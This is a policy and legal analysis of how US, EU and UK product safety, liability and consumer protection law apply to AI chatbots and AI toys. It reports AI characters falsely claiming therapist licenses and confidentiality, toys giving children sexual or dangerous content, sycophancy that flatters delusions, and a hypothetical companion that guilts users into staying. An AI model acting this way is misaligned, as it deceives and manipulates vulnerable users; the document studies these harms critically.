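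Senators Amy Klobuchar, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey wrote to Feldman in January 2026. In their letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, they cited the danger of knives and matches and a warning that AI toys disrupt children's understanding of healthy relationships. They asked how many such toys were in circulation, what independent testing the toys went through and whether the CPSC needed more authority from Congress.

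Feldman told the toy industry that the agency already had "clear and sufficient statutory authority" over toys with AI that present unreasonable risks of physical injury. He added that the agency had found no real-world injuries to children from AI in toys in its injury data, though hospital records would probably not reveal a toy's part in an accident. He reminded manufacturers of their duty to report.

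Even the panda is an uncertain case under Feldman's test. If a child follows its directions to the kitchen and gets cut, the injury is physical and the toy was operating as a talking toy does, but none of its physical characteristics caused the wound. Sexual talk is easier to classify because it causes no physical injury, which puts it outside the CPSC's authority under Feldman's interpretation.

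Before a company can sell a toy in the United States, an accredited outside laboratory must test samples against the mandatory toy standard, ASTM F963. The standard covers hazards such as small parts and accessible batteries, so an AI toy can pass every required test without anyone checking what it tells children.

The committee could in principle add tests of conversation to the standard. Such changes become mandatory unless the CPSC determines that they do not improve safety. Feldman said he was looking to industry for standards but wanted them to be "consistent with our statutory construction", which presumably limits them to physical injury. The EU's new toy law, by contrast, explicitly covers children's mental health.

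Some US states have tried to fill the gap. Maryland legislators proposed the Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act on February 12, 2026, the day before Feldman's letter. According to Retail Consumer Products Law, the bill would require a child safety assessment before sale and prohibit toys from generating sexual, violent or emotionally manipulative content. It would also bar companies from marketing an AI toy as an emotional companion, a substitute parent or a counselor. Violations could lead to mandatory recalls and penalties of up to $50,000 each. In March it was unclear whether the bill would pass.

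Maryland's legislators avoided having to define injury by treating violations as unfair, abusive or deceptive trade practices. Feldman's position may even help states that want to regulate psychological harm. A federal safety standard generally prevents a state from setting a different standard for the same risk of injury, but the CPSC will not set one for a risk it says it cannot regulate.

Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew two of the toys that PIRG tested, according to ToyNews Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). The article also reported that California would pause sales of chatbot toys for children under 16 from January 1. Child advocacy groups want major retailers to stop selling AI toys altogether (Carley, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*, 2026). In March 2026, other senators urged the FTC to investigate whether makers of AI toys were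 misleading families, according to Senator Duckworth's office (2026).

### The boundary with the FDA

Congress excluded several kinds of goods from the definition of a consumer product, including food, cars and medical devices. Other agencies generally regulate these already, so the exclusions prevent duplication. The Act uses the definition of a device that the FDA applies, so a therapy chatbot that meets this definition is outside the CPSC's authority over consumer products.

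The exclusion applies to any product that is legally a device, even if the FDA has chosen not to supervise it. If a wellness app is a device, the CPSC therefore cannot act against it under the Consumer Product Safety Act. An app that only helps people "manage stress" is not a device, so the exclusion would not protect its maker.

The FDA wrote in its wellness guidance that it may consult the CPSC about which of them has authority over a product. Both agencies may also have authority over some medical devices under other laws that the CPSC administers. Those laws cover things like flammable fabrics and hazardous substances, so they are unlikely to help with a chatbot.

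### Leadership and capacity

The CPSC has five commissioner seats, and no more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. In May 2025 President Trump removed the three Democrats. The Supreme Court allowed the removals to proceed while the litigation continued, according to Consumer Reports' *Statement on Supreme Court decision to allow firing of CPSC commissioners*. One of the two remaining Republicans announced his resignation that August, leaving Feldman as the only commissioner, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC)*.

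Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze have since joined Feldman, who remains acting chairman. Lorenze took office on September 8, 2026, which restored the quorum, according to *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). The commission can now vote on rules again, but under Feldman it seems unlikely to change its position on psychological harm.

The agency may also shrink. Its 2027 budget request proposes $135 million, 10 percent less than in 2025, and 459 employees, down from about 560 in 2017. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) and more than 130 other groups and stakeholders asked Congress to reject the cuts. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reported in November 2026 that former staff feared the agency was weaker than ever.

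Feldman instead measures performance by the number of unsafe products the agency keeps out of homes. He told Toy Fair that the agency had issued a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025. In October 2026 the CPSC announced that its inspector general had found improvements in leadership and management. Feldman is hiring specialists in AI, data science and risk analysis, but he described their work mainly as improving injury data and finding dangerous imports. The agency would also need psychologists and psychiatrists to judge whether a chatbot fosters delusions.

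The administration wants to move the CPSC's functions to the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA. The move could help officials decide who handles a borderline product, but Congress would still have to change the definitions of a device and a consumer product.

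## General product and toy safety law in Europe

The CPSC limits itself to physical injury, but EU law on unsafe consumer goods also covers risks to mental health. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, names chatbots among the products this law covers. But the Commission's view does not bind the courts, and the clearest reference to mental health is in the law's preamble.

### What makes a product safe

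The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), which has applied since December 13, 2024. It defines a product as "any item" that a business supplies to consumers, free or for money, including as part of a service. An item intended for professionals also counts if consumers are likely to use it.

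A product is safe if it presents no risk, or only "the minimum risks compatible with the product's use", under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. Those conditions include how long people actually use the product. Any other product is legally dangerous.

A company therefore can't avoid the GPSR by stating that its chatbot is not for emotional support. If the company can foresee that people will confide in the chatbot for hours every night, the chatbot has to be safe for that use. EU medical-device law, by contrast, depends on the purpose the maker states.

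Companies may still argue that a harm resulted from misuse. The Commission's original proposal covered foreseeable "use or misuse", and so did the positions of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. A table in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) shows that the negotiators then deleted "or misuse". A chatbot maker could cite the deletion if a user got dangerous advice by tricking the chatbot into ignoring its safeguards. The deletion would be a weak defence against a complaint from someone who had simply talked to a companion chatbot every evening, because that is its intended use.

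Article 6 lists what officials and companies should consider when they judge safety. Several of the factors apply readily to chatbots:

- the product's design and technical features, such as a chatbot's memory of past conversations
- its presentation, including warnings and age labels
- the people who use it, especially children, older people and people with disabilities
- separate items that determine or change how the product works, such as a language model on a distant server
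- its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities"

Because of the last factor, a company can't rely on a single test before launch. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission believes that even low-risk products with machine learning need continuous assessment. The preamble also calls for a new risk assessment when a software update substantially modifies a product and affects its safety. An update that made a chatbot much more likely to agree with its users could qualify.

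Under Article 6, a product is not dangerous merely because a safer one exists, so officials could not deem a chatbot dangerous just because a competitor's chatbot responds better to suicidal users.

### Mental health and accident reports

The GPSR's definition of a safe product refers to consumers' "health and safety" but does not mention mental health. The preamble quotes the World Health Organization's definition of health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being". It adds that safety assessments should consider the risk to mental health from digitally connected products, especially for children and other vulnerable people. Courts use a preamble to interpret the articles of an EU law, but it cannot impose a duty by itself. Here it supports reading "health" to include mental health, which fits ordinary usage, since most people would count depression as a health problem.

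The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) go further, advising businesses that a product's design and foreseen use should not endanger people's cognitive abilities or cause "depression, anxiety or poor sleep quality". Poor sleep is a much milder harm than the deaths in the American lawsuits, and a person can suffer from it without a diagnosable disorder.

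The World Health Organization defines health so broadly that almost anything that makes a person lonelier counts as damaging it, which makes the definition difficult to enforce. The GPSR tolerates minimum and acceptable risks but sets no threshold for dependence, so officials would have to decide how much is acceptable in a product that people use for company.

Manufacturers must also report accidents to the authorities without undue delay. The duty covers events "associated with the use of a product" that result in death or serious harm to health, including illnesses. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would seem to qualify. However, the same article also refers to an accident "caused by" a product, and a company could argue that nobody has established that its chatbot caused the death. If companies had to report every death linked to their chatbots, officials would no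 longer have to rely mainly on lawsuits and newspapers to learn about patterns.

### How the GPSR gives way to other laws

The GPSR covers only the product risks that specific safety requirements in other EU laws do not cover. A therapy chatbot that is a medical device must therefore follow the medical device rules first. A companion chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose falls outside those rules, so the GPSR applies to it, as it does to what the Commission calls low-risk AI products.

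In Europe, unlike in the United States, a safety law that covers psychological harm applies to chatbots that avoid medical claims, provided that chatbots count as products.

### Is stand-alone software a product?

Lawyers generally agree that the GPSR covers software inside a physical product, but they disagree about software that people download or use on its own. The European Commission says the regulation covers this software too, a position the law firm Cooley called controversial in its client alert *European Commission* (2024) because the regulation does not expressly mention it.

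In its *EU General Product Safety Regulation Frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, the European Commission argues that the words "any item" make the definition of a product wide enough to include intangible items, and that software is not among the listed exceptions, which include food, medicines and antiques. Its November 2025 guidelines specifically mention apps and chatbots. In both documents, the Commission acknowledges that only the EU courts can give a binding interpretation.

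Critics of applying the GPSR to pure software point to the law's drafting history. Dita Charanzová, who led the European Parliament's work on the GPSR, said in February 2022 that it should not cover software sold independently of physical products. According to Niang in *MEPs’ compromise effort on proposed EU General Product Safety Regulation*, she asked how anyone would link software to safety risks, which standards would apply and which authority would be in charge. Taylor Wessing later called the Commission's inclusion of pure software questionable given the legislative process.

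*No, standalone software isn’t a “product”*, a post on the technology policy blog Disruptive Competition Project, made two arguments against covering such software. The first was that an app is very unlikely to injure anyone, which became harder to believe once families began to blame chatbots for deaths. The second, that the rules suit physical goods, has held up better. For example, manufacturers must put an identifying number on the product, its packaging or an accompanying document, a requirement that fits poorly with a language model that changes every few weeks.

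The drafting history does not strongly support either side. The Commission, the Parliament and the Council all used the words "any item" in their definitions of a product, and none of those definitions named software. The Parliament evidently did not add the exclusion that Charanzová wanted.

The final text is also ambiguous about whether software counts as an "item". It defines an "online interface" as "any software", which suggests that its drafters would have named software explicitly if they had meant "item" to include it. But the safety factors include "non-embedded items" that determine how a product works, and that phrase is hard to understand unless software outside a device can be an item.

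Online services are also harder to cover, because the preamble states that the GPSR should not cover services. It does cover products that consumers use during a service. The Commission's examples include rented bicycles and gym machines, which customers operate themselves. A chatbot company could argue that it performs a service on its own servers and supplies only text. The Commission might instead compare the chatbot to a gym machine, since the user decides when to start it and what to do with it.

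A court could also divide the chatbot, treating the app on the phone as a product and the remote model as part of a service. Officials might then be able to regulate age checks and warnings in the app. They could still argue that the model determines how the app works, and that the app's safety therefore depends on the model's replies. The Commission's position is strongest for a downloaded companion app and weaker for a general-purpose chatbot used in a web browser.

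### What officials must show and what they can order

National market surveillance authorities enforce the GPSR. To act against a chatbot as dangerous, an authority must show that the chatbot presents more than a minimal, acceptable risk. The authority does not have to wait for an injury, because the law defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A "serious risk" is one that requires rapid intervention, even if its effects are not immediate, so the definition could cover dependence, which can take months to develop.

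Makers can sell a product without official approval, but they must analyze its risks, keep the documentation up to date for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. An official who suspected that a companion chatbot encouraged delusions could start by asking for this analysis. If the company had never considered that risk, the omission would be much easier to prove than the chatbot's effect on users' minds.

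Officials presume a product is safe if it meets an official European standard for the risk in question, though they can still act on evidence that it is dangerous. If no such standard or national safety rule covers the risk, officials don't presume the product is safe, and the maker has to show how it dealt with the risk.

According to the Commission's FAQ, the precautionary principle allows action when evidence is insufficient or inconclusive but a preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern. Suppose psychiatrists publish a series of cases in which long conversations with a chatbot preceded psychosis, and an expert review finds the connection plausible. An authority could then require warnings or limit session length before anyone had measured how often this happens. A newspaper story without any scientific evaluation would not be enough.

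Authorities could already use the principle under the previous law. The new law also requires companies to consider it in their own risk analysis.

| Who acts | What they can order | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A national authority, against the maker | Corrective action, a ban on sales, withdrawal or recall | The product is dangerous |
| A national authority, against an online marketplace | Removal of a listing, disabling of access to it, or a warning, within two working days | The listing offers a dangerous product |
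| The European Commission, across the EU | A ban, suspension, restriction or special conditions such as sample testing | The risk is serious, other specific EU law cannot deal with it adequately, and only EU-wide action would be effective |

National authorities get most of their powers from a separate 2019 regulation on market surveillance. EU countries may also fine companies. Once an authority in one EU country has found a product dangerous, authorities in the other 26 must presume that it is.

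The GPSR defines a recall as a measure to get a product returned, so officials would more likely order a corrective update for a chatbot. The law firm Cooley understood the Commission's view to be that app stores could qualify as online marketplaces, so officials might also act through them.

No authority is widely known to have used the GPSR against a chatbot or an AI toy, although a case could have gone unnoticed among the thousands of alerts that EU countries share every year. Officials mostly deal with more familiar dangers. Recall Atlas' *Recall roundup, week 47 2026* (2026) counted 230 recalls and safety alerts across several countries in one week of November, 153 of them from the EU and its close neighbors. Choking hazards and chargers were among the most common problems.

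### Toys with chatbots inside

A talking teddy bear is obviously a product, so the dispute over whether software counts as one doesn't arise. The EU adopted a new Toy Safety Regulation in November 2025, partly to deal with digital toys. It covers products for play by children under 14, including products that also have other uses.

Toy makers must assess a toy's possible hazards before selling it. As an example, the European Parliament's press release *Toy safety* states that manufacturers should, where appropriate, ensure that digital toys do not endanger children's mental health. A European Parliament summary describes the duty more cautiously, as taking into account the health risks of digitally connected toys, including any risk to mental health. Under either description, the maker of an AI toy would have trouble defending an assessment that covered only physical hazards.

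The words "where appropriate" give companies some discretion. A maker could claim that a toy with a few fixed phrases needs no assessment of mental health risks, and would probably be right. The same claim would be implausible for a toy that improvises conversations with a four-year-old and acts hurt when the child wants to stop. It is less clear what evidence would satisfy an inspector, because there is no test for attachment as simple as the one for small parts.

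The new regulation took effect on January 1, 2026, but will not fully apply to toys until August 1, 2030, according to the Latvian consumer regulator PTAC. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) says toys must comply with the older Toy Safety Directive until then. Compliant toys that reach the market before that date can stay on sale indefinitely, according to *EU Toy Safety Regulation 2025/2509 Published* by the testing company Bureau Veritas. A child could therefore receive a new AI toy in 2031 that its maker never had to assess under the new rules.

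The older directive already protects children's health and safety in general terms. Its specific requirements concern risks such as fire, chemicals and electricity, according to the European Commission's *Toy safety* page. If the directive's general duty includes mental health, officials can use it against an AI toy now. Otherwise, toy law does not cover the risk, so the GPSR's safety requirement applies. Either way, the maker already has a duty, although neither law describes it as clearly as the new regulation does.

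In either case, the Commission could not use its EU-wide emergency powers under the GPSR against a toy, because those powers exclude products that have their own harmonized EU rules. The powers could apply to a companion app for adults.

An app with cartoon characters is probably not a toy, even if it is popular with children, because the Toy Safety Directive excludes interactive entertainment software such as computer games. Officials would have to rely on the GPSR instead, and whether it covers software is disputed.

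### The United Kingdom

The GPSR applies in Northern Ireland. Great Britain still uses the General Product Safety Regulations 2005, which implement the EU's previous product safety law. These regulations also require products to be safe in normal and reasonably foreseeable use, but do not name software, learning functions or mental health. Officials can suspend sales, require warnings and order companies to withdraw or recall dangerous products.

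The Toys (Safety) Regulations 2011 cover toys for children under 14. A toy must not endanger anyone's safety or health when children use it as intended or in a foreseeable way, given how children behave. That wording could include psychological harm. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces product safety law alongside local trading standards officers. To address psychological harm, it would still have to work around a risk assessment method based on physical events.

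In July 2025 the UK Parliament passed the Product Regulation and Metrology Act, which lets ministers write new safety rules without a new act each time. The rules can deal with risks to people's health or safety and can place duties on online marketplaces. Ministers could use the Act to require tests of what an AI toy tells children, but it creates no duty for AI toys until they make such rules. The Act is less promising for ordinary chatbots because it covers tangible items and the software that forms part of them.

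In November 2026, at least 28 AI chatbot toys were on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing, according to Mortimer (2026) in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*. One was a plush rabbit for children aged three and up. When campaigners tested it with a young child's innocent questions, it talked about bondage and appeared to imply that a child could consent to sexual touching by an adult.

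On November 20, campaigners delivered a letter from 52 members of both houses of Parliament to the prime minister's office. The signatories, led by Baroness Finlay of Llandaff, asked the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, to use his existing powers to stop sales of AI chatbot toys to children until the toys are proven safe (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*). The article's headline cited another test, in which a toy repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. Officials could assess that risk of physical injury without deciding anything about mental health.

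The government said it was "urgently investigating" the rabbit, but it does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. Campaigners said that Amazon had removed the rabbit and reprinted its Christmas catalogue without a page of AI toys. One of the groups, Set@16, said the rabbit was off sale for only about 48 hours.

The signatories want to ban AI toys until makers prove them safe, which goes further than acting against one toy rabbit. Under the current rules, officials generally have to show that a particular toy is dangerous or breaks a requirement. The ban would reverse that burden for the whole category and would probably require new regulations. It would also remove harmless AI toys from sale along with harmful ones, although the signatories could reply that nobody knows which are harmless.

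### Compensation after the harm

Bereaved families could seek compensation under product liability law, but not from a product safety authority. According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* page, EU law has let consumers claim compensation for damage from defective products since 1985, and the EU updated the rules in 2024. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, settles two points that remain uncertain under the GPSR.

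The directive expressly covers software. The political agreement behind it excluded free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Agreement between the Council and the European Parliament*. The directive's preamble also includes software that runs in the cloud, so keeping a chatbot's model on the maker's own servers doesn't exempt it. The explicit wording helps opponents of the Commission's view of the GPSR, because it shows that EU lawmakers named software in a product law when they meant to include it.

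The directive also covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs adopt their position* reported that the Parliament had sought compensation for medically certified psychological damage during the negotiations. Severe depression or psychosis could qualify, but ordinary distress would not. A habit of talking to a chatbot instead of friends would qualify only if it developed into something a doctor would diagnose.

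A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money they lost, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, so a family could obtain chat logs and safety tests. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts may also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

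The preamble states that information is not a product, so a chatbot maker could also argue that harmful replies are information and not a fault in its software. A family would have a stronger case if it challenged design faults, such as a missing crisis response or training that rewarded flattery. The judge in the American *Garcia* case made a similar distinction between content and design.

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the new rules cover products that go on the market after that date. Some countries will be late. As of December 4, Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). An EU directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so Austrians may have to rely on older law until their parliament acts. Older law also governs products already on the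 market, so companies and claimants will probably argue about whether an older chatbot becomes a new product when its maker replaces the model.

Under the directive, manufacturers can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as they control the software, according to Januschewsky. Some EU lawmakers also want separate liability rules for AI, but centrist parties were divided over this in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The directive does not apply in Great Britain, which has its own product liability law from 1987.

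Courts hearing compensation claims and product safety authorities use different evidence. A court decides whether a defect harmed one person, usually years after the event, and can consider that person's medical history. A safety authority assesses the risk to everyone who might use the product. It can act before anyone is hurt and order changes that protect people who would never sue. If a chatbot mildly worsened the sleep of a million people, an authority might be interested, but few of those users would have a claim worth bringing.

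The GPSR and the directive can also reinforce each other. Under the directive, courts consider recalls and other official safety measures when they decide whether a product is defective. They must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A claimant might therefore cite the GPSR in a lawsuit over a chatbot, and a judge could have to decide whether software is a product under that regulation before any safety authority has addressed the question.

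## The FTC: misleading claims and unfair design

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", whatever a company sells. The FTC therefore doesn't face the obstacles that the FDA and CPSC do. A companion chatbot that makes no medical claims probably falls outside the FDA's authority, and the CPSC's acting chairman says his agency cannot consider psychological harm.

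### Who falls under Section 5

Section 5 applies to persons, partnerships and corporations, whether or not what they offer counts as a product. The FTC would therefore not have to show that an app is an "article", a dispute that could defeat a CPSC case. It has used Section 5 against sellers of loans, diet pills, video games and web services. Section 5 also covers free chatbots, because their makers still do business through them by selling subscriptions, showing advertisements or collecting data.

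Congress exempted banks, airlines and telephone companies acting as common carriers from the FTC Act because other agencies supervise them. The Act also covers only corporations that operate for their own profit or their members' profit, which leaves out most nonprofits. The FTC might therefore have no authority over a charity that ran a free support chatbot. OpenAI would be unlikely to qualify for this exemption, because a for-profit company sells ChatGPT, even though a nonprofit controls that company.

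The FTC can also act against a company that makes no medical claim. The FDA lets a company advertise that its chatbot helps people "manage stress" without treating the chatbot as a medical device, but the FTC can still ask the company for evidence that it does. A false claim that an app is safe for teenagers can violate Section 5 too, even though it has nothing to do with treating disease.

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. A bereaved family cannot sue under it, though anyone can send the agency a complaint and ask for an investigation. The FTC doesn't have to act on these complaints and usually keeps its investigations confidential, so its silence is weak evidence that it isn't interested.

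### What makes a claim deceptive

Under the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and the misleading point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that claims about health or safety are material.

To prove deception, the FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone suffered harm. This makes deception far easier to prove than a link between a chatbot and a suicide. If a company aims its advertising at a particular group, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The 1983 statement gives the example of terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure. The FTC would apply the same standard to an advertisement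 that offers an AI girlfriend to lonely men.

Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. For health claims, the FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which means research that qualified people have carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The agency wrote in its *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2022), which also covers health apps, that it generally expects randomized controlled trials in humans.

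The evidence must match the claim. A company can't support a claim that its chatbot treats depression by citing the trial of Therabot, a different product, or a survey of satisfied customers. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a case about pomegranate juice, a federal appeals court agreed with the FTC that claims about treating or preventing disease needed at least one randomized trial, but it rejected a blanket requirement of two.

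In court, the FTC still has to prove that the company lacked adequate evidence. But a company that never tested its chatbot has no evidence to offer, which hurts its case much as it would in premarket review by the FDA. Unlike in FDA review, nobody checks the evidence until the advertisements are out.

### Lumosity and the price of an untested claim

The closest precedent for claims about mental benefits is the FTC's 2016 case against Lumos Labs, which sold brain-training games called Lumosity. The company advertised that playing for 10 to 15 minutes several times a week would improve performance at work and school and delay memory loss and dementia. It also claimed that the games could reduce cognitive problems caused by stroke, brain injury, ADHD and other conditions.

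The FTC alleged that Lumos Labs had no adequate science behind these claims and had falsely said that studies proved them. The company had also collected testimonials through contests with prizes such as an iPad, without telling readers. Under the settlement, Lumos Labs needs competent and reliable scientific evidence before it makes such claims again. The court order included a $50 million judgment, but the FTC suspended all but $2 million because of the company's finances.

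The FTC's case against Lumosity's maker was that people had paid for a benefit the company couldn't substantiate. The case didn't require anyone to decide whether Lumosity was a medical device or to show that its games harmed players' brains. This approach suits a case against a chatbot maker that oversells its product. It does much less for someone who grew dependent on a chatbot whose maker advertised it honestly or hardly at all.

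Companies that sell therapy chatbots can mislead customers in some new ways. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates matters for Congress, reported in *AI Chatbots and Mental Health* in November 2026 that two companies advertise an FDA designation for accelerated review. The designation doesn't guarantee authorization, and the FDA has not authorized any chatbot for mental health care. A customer who sees the FDA's name in an advertisement may well think the agency has authorized the product, and the FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression. The experts GAO consulted also worried that users of wellness apps whose makers say they draw on therapeutic approaches may believe they are getting something comparable to professional care.

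### The complaint against Replika

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, including Encode, asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika. Encode said Replika promises users an "always-available, professional girlfriend and therapist". The groups alleged both deception and unfairness.

The advertising allegations resemble those in the Lumosity case. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) alleges that Luka advertised therapeutic and emotional benefits with no clinical validation and often misstated scientific research. The groups also accused Luka of inventing customers for testimonials and attaching real people's social media handles to make the testimonials look genuine. If the FTC confirmed this, it would have a fairly ordinary false-advertising case. Luka would have to produce evidence for its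 health claims, but that evidence would not excuse the invented testimonials.

The groups also made a more ambitious argument, that Replika's humanlike design itself deceives people into forming unhealthy attachments. But a design is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead users. Luka openly sells Replika as an AI companion, and people can become attached to software they know is software. The FTC could try to show that the design leads some users to believe that the character has feelings or needs them, but the harm the groups describe fits an unfairness claim better.

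### Characters that claim a license

The complaint about "therapist" characters is based on actual conversations. Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) concerned Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, a similar service that lets people create characters. The federation and 21 other groups signed the complaint and sent it to the FTC and to the attorneys general and licensing boards of every state.

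One Character.AI character that described itself as a licensed therapist had 46 million interactions. When the testers asked about its qualifications, it claimed two professional credentials but refused to give a license number, falsely saying that its code of ethics forbade this. A Meta character gave supposed license details for Washington, New York and Maryland, and soon for 33 other jurisdictions.

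The testers then created a trauma therapist on Character.AI and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. It still told a user that it was licensed in North Carolina and gave a license number. When a tester asked the popular Character.AI therapist about privacy, it replied that "Anything you share with me is confidential", except for legal demands. The complaint says the companies' privacy policies allow them to use what people type for purposes including product development and marketing.

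A false claim to hold a license is highly material to someone choosing a therapist. It is less certain that the claim would mislead a reasonable consumer. The companies would point out that they label the characters as AI and that users come for fiction. The groups called these warnings inconsistent, short-lived and insufficient. The FTC could also reply that someone in distress who asks directly about a license is not looking for fiction.

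The companies' terms probably wouldn't protect them. The terms prohibit users from seeking medical advice from the characters, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP and Partners File FTC Complaint Concerning Mental Health Chat(ter)bots* (2025). But a term that few people read does not correct a false statement made during a conversation, and by hosting dozens of therapist characters, the companies encourage the use that their terms forbid.

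Under both FDA rules and Section 5, it is unclear whether a chatbot's reply counts as its maker's statement, but the FTC has more ways to hold the maker responsible. Section 5 covers practices and omissions as well as statements, and courts have held companies liable for their salespeople's false claims even when the companies had prohibited those claims. If a company knows its characters falsely claim to hold licenses and keeps offering those characters, it has adopted a practice, whether or not their replies count as its own statements.

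The FTC has brought related cases over services provided by humans and by software. In 2023 BetterHelp, an online counseling service, settled for $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had promised to keep clients' mental health information private and then shared it with Facebook and other advertising companies. The FTC also acted against DoNotPay, which sold an AI "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, supported the DoNotPay case.

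### A companion that will not say good night

The FTC can act against an unfair practice even if the company has not misled anyone. Under Section 5(n), which Congress added in 1994, the agency may call a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The agency can consider public policy, but not as its main reason for finding a practice unfair.

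Suppose a company's tests show that people talk longer when the chatbot objects to their leaving. It redesigns its companion so that when a user types "good night", the character says it will be lonely and asks one more question. If the user leaves anyway, the app sends a notification ten minutes later. The company makes no health claims and advertises the character only as fun to talk to.

A user who stays up 15 minutes longer has not suffered a substantial injury. But the FTC wrote in its 1980 *Policy Statement on Unfairness* that a small harm to many people can be substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. It would look for users who regularly lost sleep or missed work, spent more than they could afford, or stayed in conversations that encouraged self-harm. It would also need evidence that the redesign contributed to these harms, because people who were already unwell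 might simply have used the app more.

Causation is somewhat easier to show than under Feldman's test at the CPSC. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a company had caused injury when its website created and delivered unverified checks, even though fraudsters had entered the stolen account details. The company's conduct did not have to be the only cause.

The company's best defense is that anyone can close an app. Under the 1980 statement, the FTC respects consumers' choices and acts against sellers who create or exploit "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". The FTC would argue that a plea from a character the user has come to love is such an obstacle, especially for a 14-year-old. That argument would be weaker for an adult who knew about the feature and had switched it on.

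Sycophancy may be harder for users to avoid than a chatbot's plea to stay, because they can't see it. GAO found that chatbots have no universal switch for turning it off. Users can reduce it with custom settings or prompts, but a person who doesn't realize that a chatbot is flattering a delusion is unlikely to try either. Companies can reduce it by adjusting the model's instructions and reward signals.

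The FTC would therefore be wise to challenge the feature that pressures users to stay when they try to leave, rather than the whole product. A companion that relieves loneliness has real benefits, and a case against the whole product would have to show harm that outweighs all of them. Pressuring users to stay has few benefits beyond the company's revenue, and the company could remove that feature while leaving the rest of the product intact.

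The FTC's most prominent case so far about making a service hard to leave is against Amazon, which agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made canceling needlessly difficult. Prime members could show the charges on their bank statements, but the harm from spending many evenings with a companion chatbot is harder to quantify.

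### Emotional harm and minors

The 1980 statement makes it hard for the FTC to treat psychological harm as unfair. The agency wrote that most substantial injuries involve money. "Unwarranted health and safety risks" can also qualify, but emotional impact and other more subjective harms "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". For example, the FTC said it would not ban an advertisement merely because it offended some viewers. In a footnote, it left open the possibility of exceptions in extreme cases where it could clearly demonstrate tangible injury, and compared these to debt collectors' harassing calls at night.

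That passage draws a different line from Feldman's. A suicide attempt, a psychotic episode or severe depression is a risk to health, so the FTC could treat it as more than emotional impact. Grief over a deleted character probably counts only as emotional impact. Dependence lies somewhere between, and the FTC would do best to prove it through its consequences, such as money spent or months away from school.

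Courts have given the FTC little help. In 2016, an appeals court paused an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, over leaked patient files. The court doubted that Section 5(n) covered the kind of intangible harm the agency had found, but it never settled the question. It later struck down the order because it required "reasonable" data security without saying what LabMD had to do. An order telling a company to stop fostering dependence would be open to the same objection, but an order to remove the good-night plea would not.

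The FTC has been bolder in cases involving minors. In July 2024, it and the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office settled with NGL Labs, whose app let people send anonymous messages to teenagers. NGL had sent users fake messages that seemed to come from people they knew, then sold them hints about the senders. It claimed that AI filtered out bullying, which the FTC said was false. The complaint also alleged that NGL acted unfairly by marketing the app to children and teenagers when it knew the app was harming them.

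NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18. This is an unusually strong remedy for largely psychological harm, close to taking a product off the market for one age group. But NGL settled, so no judge ruled on the unfairness claim, and the FTC could also rely on the company's plain lies. Ferguson wrote in a concurring statement that marketing an anonymous messaging app to teenagers is not always unfair.

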